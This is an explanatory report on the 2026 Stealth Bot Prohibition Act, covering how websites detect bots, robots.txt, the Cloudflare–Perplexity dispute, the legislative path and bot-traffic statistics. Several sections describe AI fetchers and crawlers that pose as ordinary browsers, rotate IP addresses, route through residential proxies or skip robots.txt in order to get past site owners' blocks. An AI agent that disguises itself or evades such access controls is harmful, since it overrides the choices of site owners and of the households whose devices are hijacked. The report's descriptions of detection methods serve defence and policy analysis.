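# The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act: Laurel Lee's 2026 bill on undisclosed web bots

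## What is a stealth bot, and how do websites recognise bots?

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) is a bill in the US House of Representatives about bots, software that visits websites automatically. Rep. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Gus Bilirakis, another Florida Republican. It would require bot operators to tell the sites their bots visit who they are and what they want. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could seek civil penalties from those who don't. A stealth bot, roughly, is one that visits without that disclosure. The sponsors have in mind bots that gather articles and other content for AI companies while posing as human readers, but Brown (2026) points out in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*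 that the bill defines bots much more broadly.

### One web request

To load a page, a browser or bot sends the site's server a request, a short message that names the page and includes a few lines of description called headers. The request comes from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and the server sends its reply to that address. Public registers list which company holds each block of addresses, so the server's owner can work out whether a request came from, say, a home broadband provider or a cloud company that rents out computers. The server returns either the page or an error code such as 403 ("forbidden"), and usually records the request in a log. Apart from what scripts on the page send back later, that log is most of what a site owner knows about a visitor.

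The header that matters most here is the user-agent string, a line of text in which the software names itself. When the AI search company Perplexity fetches a page under its own name, the line looks like this (the dots replace a link to a page about the bot):

`Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko; compatible; Perplexity-User/1.0; ...)`

And here, with some technical details cut, is the line that Chrome sends from a Mac, or that any other program can send in Chrome's place:

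`Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; ...) AppleWebKit/537.36 (...) Chrome/124.0.0.0 Safari/537.36`

Most of this is historical clutter that browsers and bots share. The useful part of the first string is the bot's name, which an operator can simply leave out. The search crawler of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a complete Chrome-on-a-Mac string and only adds "OAI-SearchBot" and a link at the end.

A server has no way to verify the header, as Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, note in their study of how AI services read the web. It can check the address, though. OpenAI publishes the addresses its bots use, so a site can catch an impostor that calls itself GPTBot but connects from somewhere else. This does nothing about a bot that calls itself Chrome, because real Chrome users connect from everywhere. (Some operators now sign their requests cryptographically, which proves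 a name, but again only for operators who choose to give one.)

### robots.txt

Site owners tell bots what they may visit through robots.txt, a public text file at the top level of the site. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives these two lines as the way to keep its training crawler off an entire site:

`User-agent: ClaudeBot`
`Disallow: /`

A crawler (a bot that visits many pages and copies or indexes them) should first download the file and look for the group of rules that names it. If there is none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers. If that group is missing too, no rules apply. If an "allow" and a "disallow" line both match a page, the crawler follows the line with the more specific path.

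Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994, and the internet's technical standards body published it as a formal standard, *RFC 9309*, in 2022. In it, Koster, Illyes and colleagues describe rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and add that these "are not a form of access authorization". The capitalised MUSTs in the document only define what counts as following the standard. The server doesn't check whether a visitor has read the file, and it will deliver a forbidden page unless the owner has set up a separate block. Koster and colleagues also warn that listing a path in robots.txt makes that path public.

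Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so a company can change its policy, as OpenAI did. Cloudflare, which runs a network between many websites and their visitors and sells tools for blocking bots, published a test in August 2025. In that test, the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed access. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed the commitment from its documentation that December, reasoning that a fetch started by a user is not automated crawling. OpenAI now states that the rules "may not apply" to such visits. When Chen and colleagues ran their tests between September and November 2026, they saw no request for the file from OpenAI's fetcher, whereas Anthropic's had read it within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Their own robots.txt allowed all bots, so the tests show that OpenAI's fetcher didn't check the file, not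 that it overrode a refusal.

### What AI companies' bots come for

AI companies send bots to websites for four main reasons, and the larger companies use a different bot name for each so that site owners can treat the bots differently. The names below come from the companies' documentation and from Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, a directory of AI crawlers.

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
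|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | none listed |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | PerplexityBot |
| Fetching a page to answer a question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | Perplexity-User |
| Acting for a user | ChatGPT Agent | Claude-Agent | none listed |

A training crawler copies pages in bulk to collect text for training a model. A search crawler stores pages so that the service can find them later and link to them. Both work ahead of time, before a user asks a question. A third kind of visit happens while the user waits. If someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's election, the service fetches a few pages and the model uses them to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, whether the pages come live from the site or from an index. An AI agent carries out a task on the site, for instance by operating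 a browser for the user.

A publisher might want to appear in ChatGPT's search results but refuse to supply training data. OpenAI allows this, though if a site admits both its search and training bots, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. In October 2026, Anthropic also began to honour a general "no AI training" signal. These controls depend on the bot giving its name, because a request for a page looks the same whether the text will train a model or answer one person's question. This is the reason for asking operators to disclose a bot's purpose as well as their identity.

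### Passing for a person

The easiest way for a bot to disguise itself is to send a browser's user-agent string. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect this. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks (such as a home town or a favourite food) that the server filled in differently for each distinct visitor. Two months later they asked AI chatbots about these people. If a chatbot gave someone's home town as Los Angeles, and only one visitor had ever seen "Los Angeles" on that page, then that visitor's copy had reached the chatbot. They required at least two such matches before drawing a conclusion.

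They could trace sources for 18 chatbots, and six of those had used visitors that presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the extreme case and seems to rotate through a long list of browser names. The method can't show who sent each visitor, which might have been the chatbot's maker or a supplier.

Chen and colleagues put a tag in the web address of every test page so that they could recognise a request whatever name it carried. When they asked xAI's Grok model to read a page, the requests that arrived were labelled as Safari or Chrome on a Mac, and there were typically six per question. They came from 7,774 different IP addresses, nearly a new one for each request, across about 1,260 networks. OpenAI's requests came from one network and Anthropic's from two.

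Copying a browser's user-agent string does not fully disguise a bot. None of these fetchers, including xAI's, ran the scripts on a page, which a real Chrome would do, and a site can test for that. An automated browser passes this test because the operator runs a genuine browser and lets software do the clicking and typing. The scripts run, and the technical details that a site can collect about the browser are authentic, so the site has to look at behaviour instead. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of seven AI browsing agents, found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished them from people and from one another. A detector built on such signs caught all seven, while Cloudflare's caught one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports perfect accuracy in sorting agents, crawlers and humans, but only by combining the timing of requests, details of the encrypted connection, headers and behaviour.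 However, its human visitors all browsed on the researchers' own laptop, and a newspaper's readers would be far harder to sort.

The remaining clue is the IP address. A request from a cloud company's network is suspicious, since few people browse the web from a rented server. A residential proxy removes this clue by routing the bot's traffic through the proxy company's network and then through a device in someone's home, so the request reaches the website from the household's IP address.

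Households often don't know that their devices are part of a proxy network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) describes devices sold with the software already installed and apps that contain hidden proxy code. Other apps openly pay people for their "unused bandwidth". Google estimates that one network, NetNut, controlled at least two million devices, including smart TVs and streaming boxes, before Google and the FBI acted against it in July 2026. After disrupting another network, IPIDEA, in January, Google saw operators whose networks had been disrupted buy capacity from competitors and continue as resellers.

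The News/Media Alliance, the US publishers' trade body that wrote the bill, accuses many bot operators of hijacking home devices in this way. Google's account confirms the hijacking, but the customers it describes are criminals and spies, not AI companies. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) cites earlier research in which scraping bots increasingly used these services to get past commercial defences. xAI's addresses would fit a residential proxy too. Of 100 sampled requests checked by hand, 62 came from internet or phone companies. Many of those companies also sell hosting, though, and Chen and colleagues could not fully separate the two.

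An unusual delay between the first two steps of a connection can reveal a proxy. The household device usually completes the opening handshake itself, but the handshake that sets up encryption has to travel back to the bot.

### Blocking, counting and charging

Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity suggests that blocking a bot by name may not keep its operator out. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity kept reading pages from which they had barred both of its declared bots. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes how Corral, Singhal and colleagues tested this. They registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. Perplexity still answered questions about the sites' contents. Cloudflare saw requests arrive under the Chrome string printed above,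 from changing addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and put this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across all the sites it could observe.

Perplexity rejected the analysis, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. It said that its visits are user-driven and that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. This reply mostly concerns volume, and Cloudflare, which sells bot protection, may well have the daily total wrong. But the reply doesn't explain how the contents of blocked, unindexed sites reached Perplexity's answers, and even an occasional visit through BrowserBase would look to the site just like the disguised visits Cloudflare described.

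Blocking IP addresses works badly against residential proxies, because the bot's next request comes from another household's address and the block may shut out a human reader in the first household. Google warns that people whose devices end up in these networks can find their ordinary browsing flagged or refused. Detection is still possible, and Corral and colleagues report that the disguised crawler failed the challenges Cloudflare uses to test suspicious visitors. But some human readers also have to complete each challenge a site adds.

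Visit counts can overstate or understate how many people read a page. A disguised bot adds to the count of human readers, and a fetcher that sends six requests for one question adds six. But one fetch can also serve many people. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused a page fetched for one customer to answer another's question, OpenAI for about half an hour and the other two for a day or more.

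Charging bot operators is even harder. A site can bill only an operator it can identify, and a bot that passes for a person gets the page on the same terms as a human visitor. Even when a bot identifies itself, a publisher that charges per fetch is paid once and cannot see how many answers later use the page. Disclosure would help sites identify whom to bill, but it would not show them how often their content is reused.

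### Resellers and other intermediaries

Some operators collect content to resell. Their bots copy articles, and the buyers, who may want training data or material for an AI service, don't need to visit the original site. The publisher's log shows at most the reseller's bot, and often only what looks like a human reader. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, describes a growing "reseller market" in AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. In the same article, Amelia Binder of Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, says that most stealth bots on its sites take content against its terms, which their operators then pass off as their own or resell. Both speak for companies that want the bill passed, and neither gives a figure for the trade, so its size is unclear.

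AI companies also get web content from search engines, which crawl under their own names. Seiden and colleagues found that ten of their 18 chatbots returned text that had been shown only to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or the smaller search engine Brave. In many cases, the chatbot and the crawler belonged to different companies. Anthropic's use of Brave is public knowledge, but nobody had publicly documented that Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen returned text from Google's crawler. The researchers then took half of their sites offline and disallowed all bots in robots.txt on the other half, and 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from both groups. A site owner who wants to keep future pages from a chatbot supplied by a search engine may have to leave that search engine's index too, and lose the readers it brings.

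## How did the bill come about, and where does it stand in Congress?

AdExchanger reports that the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media brands, drafted the bill. The Alliance takes publishers to Washington every year to meet lawmakers. Its head, Danielle Coffey, credits the 2025 meetings with helping to inspire the proposal, according to *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

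By July 2026, legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah had already proposed AI transparency rules, and New York's legislature had passed a bill much like the federal one. The federal bill would leave state laws in force, so it would set a minimum, though the News/Media Alliance describes it as an attempt to set "one common-sense standard" for the whole country.

### From draft to committee

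Laurel Lee introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis as co-leads. According to the U.S. Congress, it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The text on Lee's website, U.S. Congress' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), is a seven-page draft dated 17 July.

The committee's leaders decide whether a bill gets a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend it and vote on sending it to the full House. Most bills never get that far. *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026) reported on 30 September that H.R. 9915 was still with the committee. No hearing or markup appears to have followed by early December.

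### The campaign for more sponsors

Other members can sign on to a bill as co-sponsors, which shows the committee's leaders how much support it has. The News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* asks publishers to press their own representatives to co-sponsor. It supplies talking points, a fact sheet, ready-made social media posts and an editorial, "Stop the Bad Bots to Save the News", which newspapers can print under Coffey's name or use as the basis for their own. *Stop the Bad Bots*, an op-ed in the San Saba News, a local Texas paper, has nearly the same title and also calls for a licensing market. Similar editorials in many local papers would therefore be stronger evidence of a well-organised campaign than of editors reaching the same view independently. In August, a month after the bill was introduced, the Alliance still listed only the three original House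 sponsors.

Guaglione (2026), in *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*, reported that more than 300 news publishers would go to Capitol Hill on 29 September for their annual meetings with senators, other members of Congress and their staff. (The number in the headline refers to executives, so there may have been fewer companies.) Coffey put the group at about twice the previous year's size. It included Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast; Mike Reed, who runs USA Today Co.; and Debi Chirichella, the president of Hearst Magazines and chair of the Alliance's board. The next day the Alliance and America's Newspapers, another trade body, hosted sessions for publishers and lawmakers.

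### The Senate bill

Seven weeks later, on 18 November, Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in the Senate. The September visitors had included Pat Dorsey, who chairs America's Newspapers and publishes the Santa Fe New Mexican in Luján's home state. The Alliance's campaign relies on such local connections, but this one isn't proof that the visit prompted the Senate bill.

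On the day of the introduction, the News/Media Alliance released a letter of support from 131 organisations. The Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026) describes the signatories as news publishers, content industries, and "tech and more", from dozens of US states and countries. The signatories thanked the two senators and asked other senators to co-sponsor the bill, according to Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*.

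The first detailed opposition to the Senate bill came within a week. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Daly and Noble (2026) argued in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots* that the bill would miss its target and hurt everyone else. They say it would require bots to identify themselves to websites so that sites can block bad ones more easily.

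The House bill has the same central idea. But two bills with the same title and aim can still differ in their definitions, exceptions and penalties, so an analysis of the House bill's clauses may not apply to the Senate's. Both chambers must also approve identical text before it can go to the president. If the wording differs, either one chamber must accept the other's version or the two must negotiate a common one.

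### What the sponsors say it is for

The three House sponsors issued largely the same press release on 23 July, but their personal statements give different reasons for the bill.

Rep. Laurel Lee talks about website operators in general and doesn't mention journalism. She says operators are too often "left in the dark" about who is accessing their systems, and that the bill would help businesses protect their networks and proprietary information.

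Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) describes the main harm as scrapers taking creative work without consent. Foushee adds that bots posing as people undermine the standards that protect consumers. She also stresses that state attorneys general, as well as the FTC, could sue offenders.

In *Bilirakis, Lee, and Foushee Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), Rep. Gus Bilirakis calls it "simply wrong" for AI bots to take news organisations' work and make money from it without permission or payment. He presents the bill as support for local journalism.

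The Senate sponsors also give priority to intellectual property. Wicker's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill as a response to bots that "threaten Americans' intellectual property".

The House text fits Lee's reasons best. It deals with disclosure and with bots that burden a site, and it doesn't require anyone to ask permission or pay. A company whose bot truthfully announced that it was collecting articles to train a model could keep copying them unless the publisher blocked the bot, and would owe nothing under the bill. Bilirakis would get what he wants only if publishers could use the disclosed information to gain bargaining power.

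The variety of reasons for supporting the bill probably helps it in the short run, since a member can back it out of concern for network security, artists or local newspapers. It may divide supporters later, because members who mainly want publishers to be paid have reason to ask for more than disclosure, and those who mainly want secure networks have little reason to agree.

### What the backers want from it

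Lee's list of supporters includes News Corp, The New York Times, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, the US arm of Axel Springer, USA Today Co, McClatchy, Advance Local, Vox Media and the Tampa Bay Times. It also includes the conservative news company Newsmax, so the support crosses political lines within the news business. Foushee's version adds ASCRL, a licensing body for visual artists, and quotes the head of the Society of Composers & Lyricists in support.

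Reddit is the outlier because it is a discussion site whose users write most of the content, but it shares the publishers' interest in controlling access. AdExchanger reports that Reddit planned to test letting only logged-in users read the site, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. Requiring bots to identify themselves might let such a site protect its content while keeping more pages open.

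As soon as bots began to comply, publishers could turn away unwanted ones, which would cut their hosting bills and, they say, stop bot traffic from slowing their sites for readers. But many publishers are hoping for licensing income. According to Abu-Fadel, Coffey argues that once a bot identifies itself, the publisher can admit it or block it, and a licence becomes a possible next step. David Buttle, who founded the publisher coalition SPUR, argues that scraping is attractive because it is cheap, so if getting around a publisher's blocks becomes more expensive or legally risky, paying for a licence becomes more attractive.

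James Silverberg, who heads ASCRL, likewise calls transparency the foundation of any effective licensing market. ASCRL's business is licensing, and the News/Media Alliance runs an AI licensing programme for its members. The "common-sense" transparency measure in the Alliance's campaign is also part of a commercial plan, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Reed was open about this before the September trip, when he told Guaglione that publishers deserve "attribution, control, and fair compensation" if their work contributes to AI products.

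Disclosure also wouldn't necessarily lead to licensing deals. Blocking a bot gives a publisher bargaining power only if the AI company can't easily get the same material elsewhere, and some chatbots already use search engines' copies of web pages. A publisher with exclusive reporting or a large archive would be in a stronger position than one whose stories also appear on many other sites.

Backers also disagree about whom they are fighting. Lynch accuses AI companies of using disguised bots to steal journalism and then competing with its publishers. Coffey more often talks about foreign operators. Her statement in Lee's press release refers to "malicious foreign actors", but the nearly identical statement on the Alliance's website omits the word "foreign". The House bill does not distinguish between foreign and American operators, but the foreign threat may be the more persuasive argument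 in Congress. Conan Gallaty, who runs the Tampa Bay Times, told AdExchanger that there was "a lot of interest" from both parties, and the article suggests that national security concerns could help the bill advance.

### Where AI companies stand

Bria is the only AI developer on the House sponsors' lists of supporters. In Foushee's release, Vered Horesh, its chief AI strategy officer, asks for the disclosure rule to cover Bria's own bots and says that companies that scrape secretly have something to hide. Her support shows that at least one developer thinks it can operate under the rule, but a company that already identifies its bots would give up little by supporting it and might gain if its competitors had to identify theirs.

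Those lists don't include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Perplexity or the large technology trade associations. Their absence doesn't mean they oppose the bill, and the companies' interests may differ. A duty to disclose would change less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already name their bots by purpose, than for a company that sends requests under browser names. In disputes over robots.txt and blocking, both OpenAI and Perplexity have argued that a visit started by a user differs from ordinary crawling. If they lobby on the bill, an exception for such visits would be an obvious request.

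The "tech" signatories of the November letter don't settle the matter either, because "tech" could mean a company that sells bot-blocking tools or a platform like Reddit as easily as a company that builds AI models.

### What happens on 3 January 2027

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that the House and Senate haven't both passed by then lapses. The Senate bill was introduced less than seven weeks before that deadline, and by 5 December about four weeks remained.

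In that time, the bill would normally have to get through committee in at least one chamber and pass both, and the chambers would have to settle any differences between their versions. Congressional leaders can speed this up by attaching a small bill to a larger one that has to pass before the end of the year, and the Senate can save time by approving a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Neither appears to be under way for this bill, so it will very probably lapse.

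Coffey hoped that a bill "so reasonable and on its face unobjectionable" would have the best possible chance. EFF's objections make quick, uncontested passage harder. The Trump administration's position is also uncertain. AdExchanger notes that the administration has generally opposed stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind China, but was also working on its own AI oversight framework.

If the bill lapses, its supporters can start again in the 120th Congress, which begins the same day. A sitting member of each chamber would have to reintroduce it. It would get a new number and a new committee referral, and its co-sponsors would have to sign on again. The sponsors could file the same text or change it, for instance to make the House and Senate versions match or to add exceptions that critics have asked for.

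Bills are routinely reintroduced. For example, Sen. Ben Ray Luján's *Luján Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Protect Consumers in the Online Ticket Marketplace* announces that he and Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, have reintroduced a bill to strengthen enforcement of the 2016 law against software that buys up event tickets. Both sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the FTC, so Luján would be well placed to argue there for a new stealth bot bill.

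The House bill would take effect 180 days after enactment. Even if the new Congress passed the same text quickly and the president signed it in mid-June 2027, bot operators would have until mid-December to comply.

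## How much disguised bot traffic is there, and what does it cost?

The sponsors open their case by claiming that bots "now account for more than half of all global web traffic". Office of Rep. Laurel Lee's *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) gives no source for this figure. Even if it is right, it covers all bots, and the bill is only about the ones that hide who they are.

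### Where "more than half" comes from

The figure probably comes from Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), published three months before the bill. Thales, which sells bot protection under the Imperva brand, classed 53% of the web traffic it observed in 2025 as automated. The share was 51% the year before, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). Thales defines a bot as any software that runs automated tasks on the internet, so the 53% includes Google's search crawler as well as programs that try out stolen passwords.

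Thales splits this traffic into "bad" bots (40% of all traffic) and good ones (13%), which include search engines and harmless AI crawlers. The News/Media Alliance may have had this split in mind when it wrote that most bots harm content providers by hiding their identities, overloading servers and stealing content. Three quarters of bot traffic was bad by Thales's definition, but that definition also covers password attacks and ticket scalping, and bad bots attacked financial companies more than any other industry.

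Thales also breaks the traffic down by industry. On news sites, whose publishers are campaigning for the bill, bad bots made up about 31% of traffic, good bots 6% and people 63%. Bots' combined share there was little more than a third, though the same report is probably the source of the "more than half" figure.

The sponsors also say that malicious bot activity is growing "at an alarming rate". Thales reports that bad bots rose from 37% to 40% of traffic in a year. Its count of AI-driven attacks rose 12.5-fold, but Thales notes in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots that year, which may account for some of the increase.

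### How much of the traffic is AI

More recently, in June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people on its network, well over a year earlier than he had expected. Digital Applied's *AI Crawler & Bot Traffic 2026* (2026) gives the bots' share as 57.5%, but this counts only requests for HTML, the page itself. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) puts their share of all requests at 35.5% in the third quarter. The gap probably exists because a person's browser loads a page and then fetches its images, scripts and fonts, while many bots take only the page. The HTML figure is more useful to a publisher who wants to know who is reading its articles.

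AI bots are a smaller group, and estimates of their size vary widely. TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for bots, counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025. By the last quarter of the year it was one for every 31, or about 3% of visits, as Digiday reported. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) cites the data company 51Degrees for that much higher share and for growth of more than 60% in a year. The two companies track different websites and define "AI bot" differently, so their estimates of the share aren't comparable, but both show the traffic growing fast.

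The mix of bots is changing too. In TollBit's data, training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits from retrieval bots rose by around 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. The security firm HUMAN reported the highest growth rate, 7,851% in a year for AI agents, which Fortune (2026) repeated. Agents started from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) points out that they remained a tiny percentage of the total.

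Cloudflare, TollBit, Thales and HUMAN all sell to website owners who are worried about bots. They also have the best data, because few others can watch traffic across thousands of sites.

Much of the AI traffic that bot-protection companies measure isn't disguised. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports third-quarter data from DataDome, one of these companies. *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* (Brooker, 2026) reports that those two companies' AI bots visited websites the most over the year to 29 May. Both Amazon and Meta run crawlers that identify themselves by name.

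### Why nobody has a good count of the disguised ones

Counts of disguised bots include only the ones that were detected, because a bot that passes for a person is counted as a person. Thales acknowledges this limit in its AI figures, which cover only bots that declare themselves or that its systems can detect. It believes the undetected part is much larger but can't measure it.

Many websites would not detect even a crude bot. DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites blocked none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). A publisher's estimate of its own stealth traffic therefore depends heavily on which detection tool it has bought.

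Some bots also pretend to be well-known AI bots, so a publisher who counts visits by name may blame OpenAI for someone else's scraper. Forrester (2026), in *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, checked the logs of one small, brand-new website and found that most visitors calling themselves AI assistants were impostors. An established newspaper might see a very different mix.

The News/Media Alliance told MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* that deceptive bots make up more than 50% of traffic on some publisher sites. About a month earlier, GovTech's *New York May Ban Identity-Concealing Bots From News Sites* gave New York publishers' claim that more than 50% of traffic at some news sites is "non-human", which would include Google's crawler and every other bot that gives its name. The Alliance's claim could be true of particular sites, since Thales's 31% is an average.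 But neither the Alliance nor the New York publishers name the sites or explain how they told deceptive bots from honest ones.

Controlled tests can prove that bots disguise themselves, but they are poor at measuring how often. In August 2025, Cloudflare tested Perplexity by asking it about Cloudflare's own test sites. The test is good evidence of disguised access, but because Cloudflare prompted the visits, it can't show how often Perplexity reads ordinary publishers' pages this way. To estimate that, Cloudflare relied on its wider network data, which Perplexity disputes. Even the low end of Cloudflare's daily estimate is more than 65 times the number of requests Perplexity admitted to making through BrowserBase.

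### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Lee's press release mentions crawlers that ignore industry standards in the same sentence as crawlers that disguise themselves. The two groups overlap, but many bots ignore robots.txt under their own names.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran the largest controlled test. They collected 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites in February and March 2025. On one busy site they also changed robots.txt every two weeks, making it stricter each time. After a baseline period, the file asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then limited most of them to a single directory, and finally banned most of them from everything. (Eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two rules.)

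Under the ban, a bot could still legitimately fetch robots.txt itself, so the researchers scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to that file. A bot that read the rules and left would score 100%. Average compliance was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single directory and 26% for the ban. The averages hide enormous differences:

| Bot | Operator | Promised to comply? | Single directory | Full ban |
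|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | yes | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | no | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | yes | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | no | 0% | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome | various | unknown | 28% | 1% |

HeadlessChrome is a browser that runs without a window, and scrapers often use it. The best-known AI companies complied well with the ban, while Apple complied poorly despite its promise. But the study covered only one site over a few weeks, and Kim and colleagues identified bots by the names they gave, so an impostor's requests counted against the real bot. They found signs that impostors accounted for some of the violations. In the final test, 15 of the 47 bots didn't open robots.txt, so they couldn't have followed its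 instructions.

Other studies from around that time had similar results. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier test of seven AI bots, in which all but Bytespider had promised to follow the file and did. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that earlier research found major AI crawlers generally compliant and AI bots as a whole only moderately so.

TollBit's figures look worse for the AI companies. In the second quarter of 2025, 13.26% of AI bot requests went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. The 15% is a share of fetchers rather than requests, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures.

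TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy. This matters most for ChatGPT-User, which reached disallowed pages on more sites than any other bot of its kind. Its perfect score in the table dates from before OpenAI said that robots.txt may not apply to visits requested by users. Publishers can reasonably object to that policy, but OpenAI announced it and the bot identifies itself. Most of the best-documented violations of robots.txt in 2026 therefore don't involve stealth.

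### Does the traffic come from Russia and China?

Danielle Coffey told AdExchanger that many of the bots originate in Russia and China, and the Alliance's statement makes the same claim, but neither offers any data.

Some evidence points to China, but not all of it concerns disguised bots. In the Duke University logs that Kim and colleagues studied, YisouSpider, a Chinese search engine's crawler, made 16% of all visits, more than any other bot. Another Chinese search engine, Baidu, made 2% and Russia's Yandex only 0.3%, and all three identified themselves. Suppliers of the Chinese chatbot Kimi, made by Moonshot AI, used disguised visitors, but requests triggered by Grok, from the American company xAI, are also disguised as ordinary browsers.

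The US sends 53.5% of the world's bot traffic, according to an analysis by Decodo, a company that sells proxies, reported by PPC Land. This figure doesn't refute Coffey's claim about Russia and China, because an IP address gives the location of the last machine the traffic passed through. If a company in Shenzhen rents a server in Virginia, its bot looks American. Routing the bot through a proxy in an Ohio home has the same effect.

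The same problem undermines the Alliance's claim. The Alliance says that many bots hide behind hijacked devices in American homes. If the disguise works, the publisher sees an American address and has no simple way to know that the operator is in China. An investigator might trace the proxy network to its customers, but ordinary server logs don't contain enough information to calculate a percentage.

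### Server load

Publishers rarely say how much bots cost them. Axel Springer is an exception. Its lobbyist Amelia Binder told AdExchanger that 25% of Politico's hosting costs go to bot management, which the company "didn't budget for". Without the total, that could mean thousands of dollars or millions. The figure presumably covers defences against every kind of unwanted bot, disguised or not, and it comes from a company that wants the bill passed. Tim Kennedy, who runs Advance Media New York, also told GovTech about the cost of "added defensive technology" but gave no figure.

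Bandwidth may be a small part of what bots cost a mostly text site. Human and automated visitors to Duke's 36 sites together downloaded about 63 gigabytes during the study, which would cost a few dollars at ordinary cloud prices. Sudden bursts of traffic do more harm. YisouSpider took about half of the 17 gigabytes that known bots downloaded, much of it in a spike in mid-March. Kim and colleagues cite accounts of websites going offline under thousands of download requests from AI scrapers. Thales found that 4% of AI crawler sessions set off its rules against denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a server with requests until it fails.

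Bots may affect non-profit organisations more than newspapers. Thales classed 58% of the traffic to non-profit sites as bad bots, nearly twice the share for news. That figure again covers all malicious automation, so it doesn't show how much of the traffic comes from AI companies.

A request costs a website owner as much to answer whether it comes from a declared bot, such as Meta's crawler, or from a bot posing as Chrome, but the owner can block the declared bot more easily.

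### Lost readers and revenue

Publishers are losing visits, but it is unclear how much of the loss is due to AI. *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that visits to the top million websites have fallen by 12.2% since 2022, while the number of people online has grown by 24%. Rijo's possible explanations include AI answers, apps, unusually high traffic during the pandemic and a revised count of internet users. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that publishers' page views fell 6% between 2024 and 2025, which it calls normal for a year without a major election. It also reports that small publishers lost the most search traffic.

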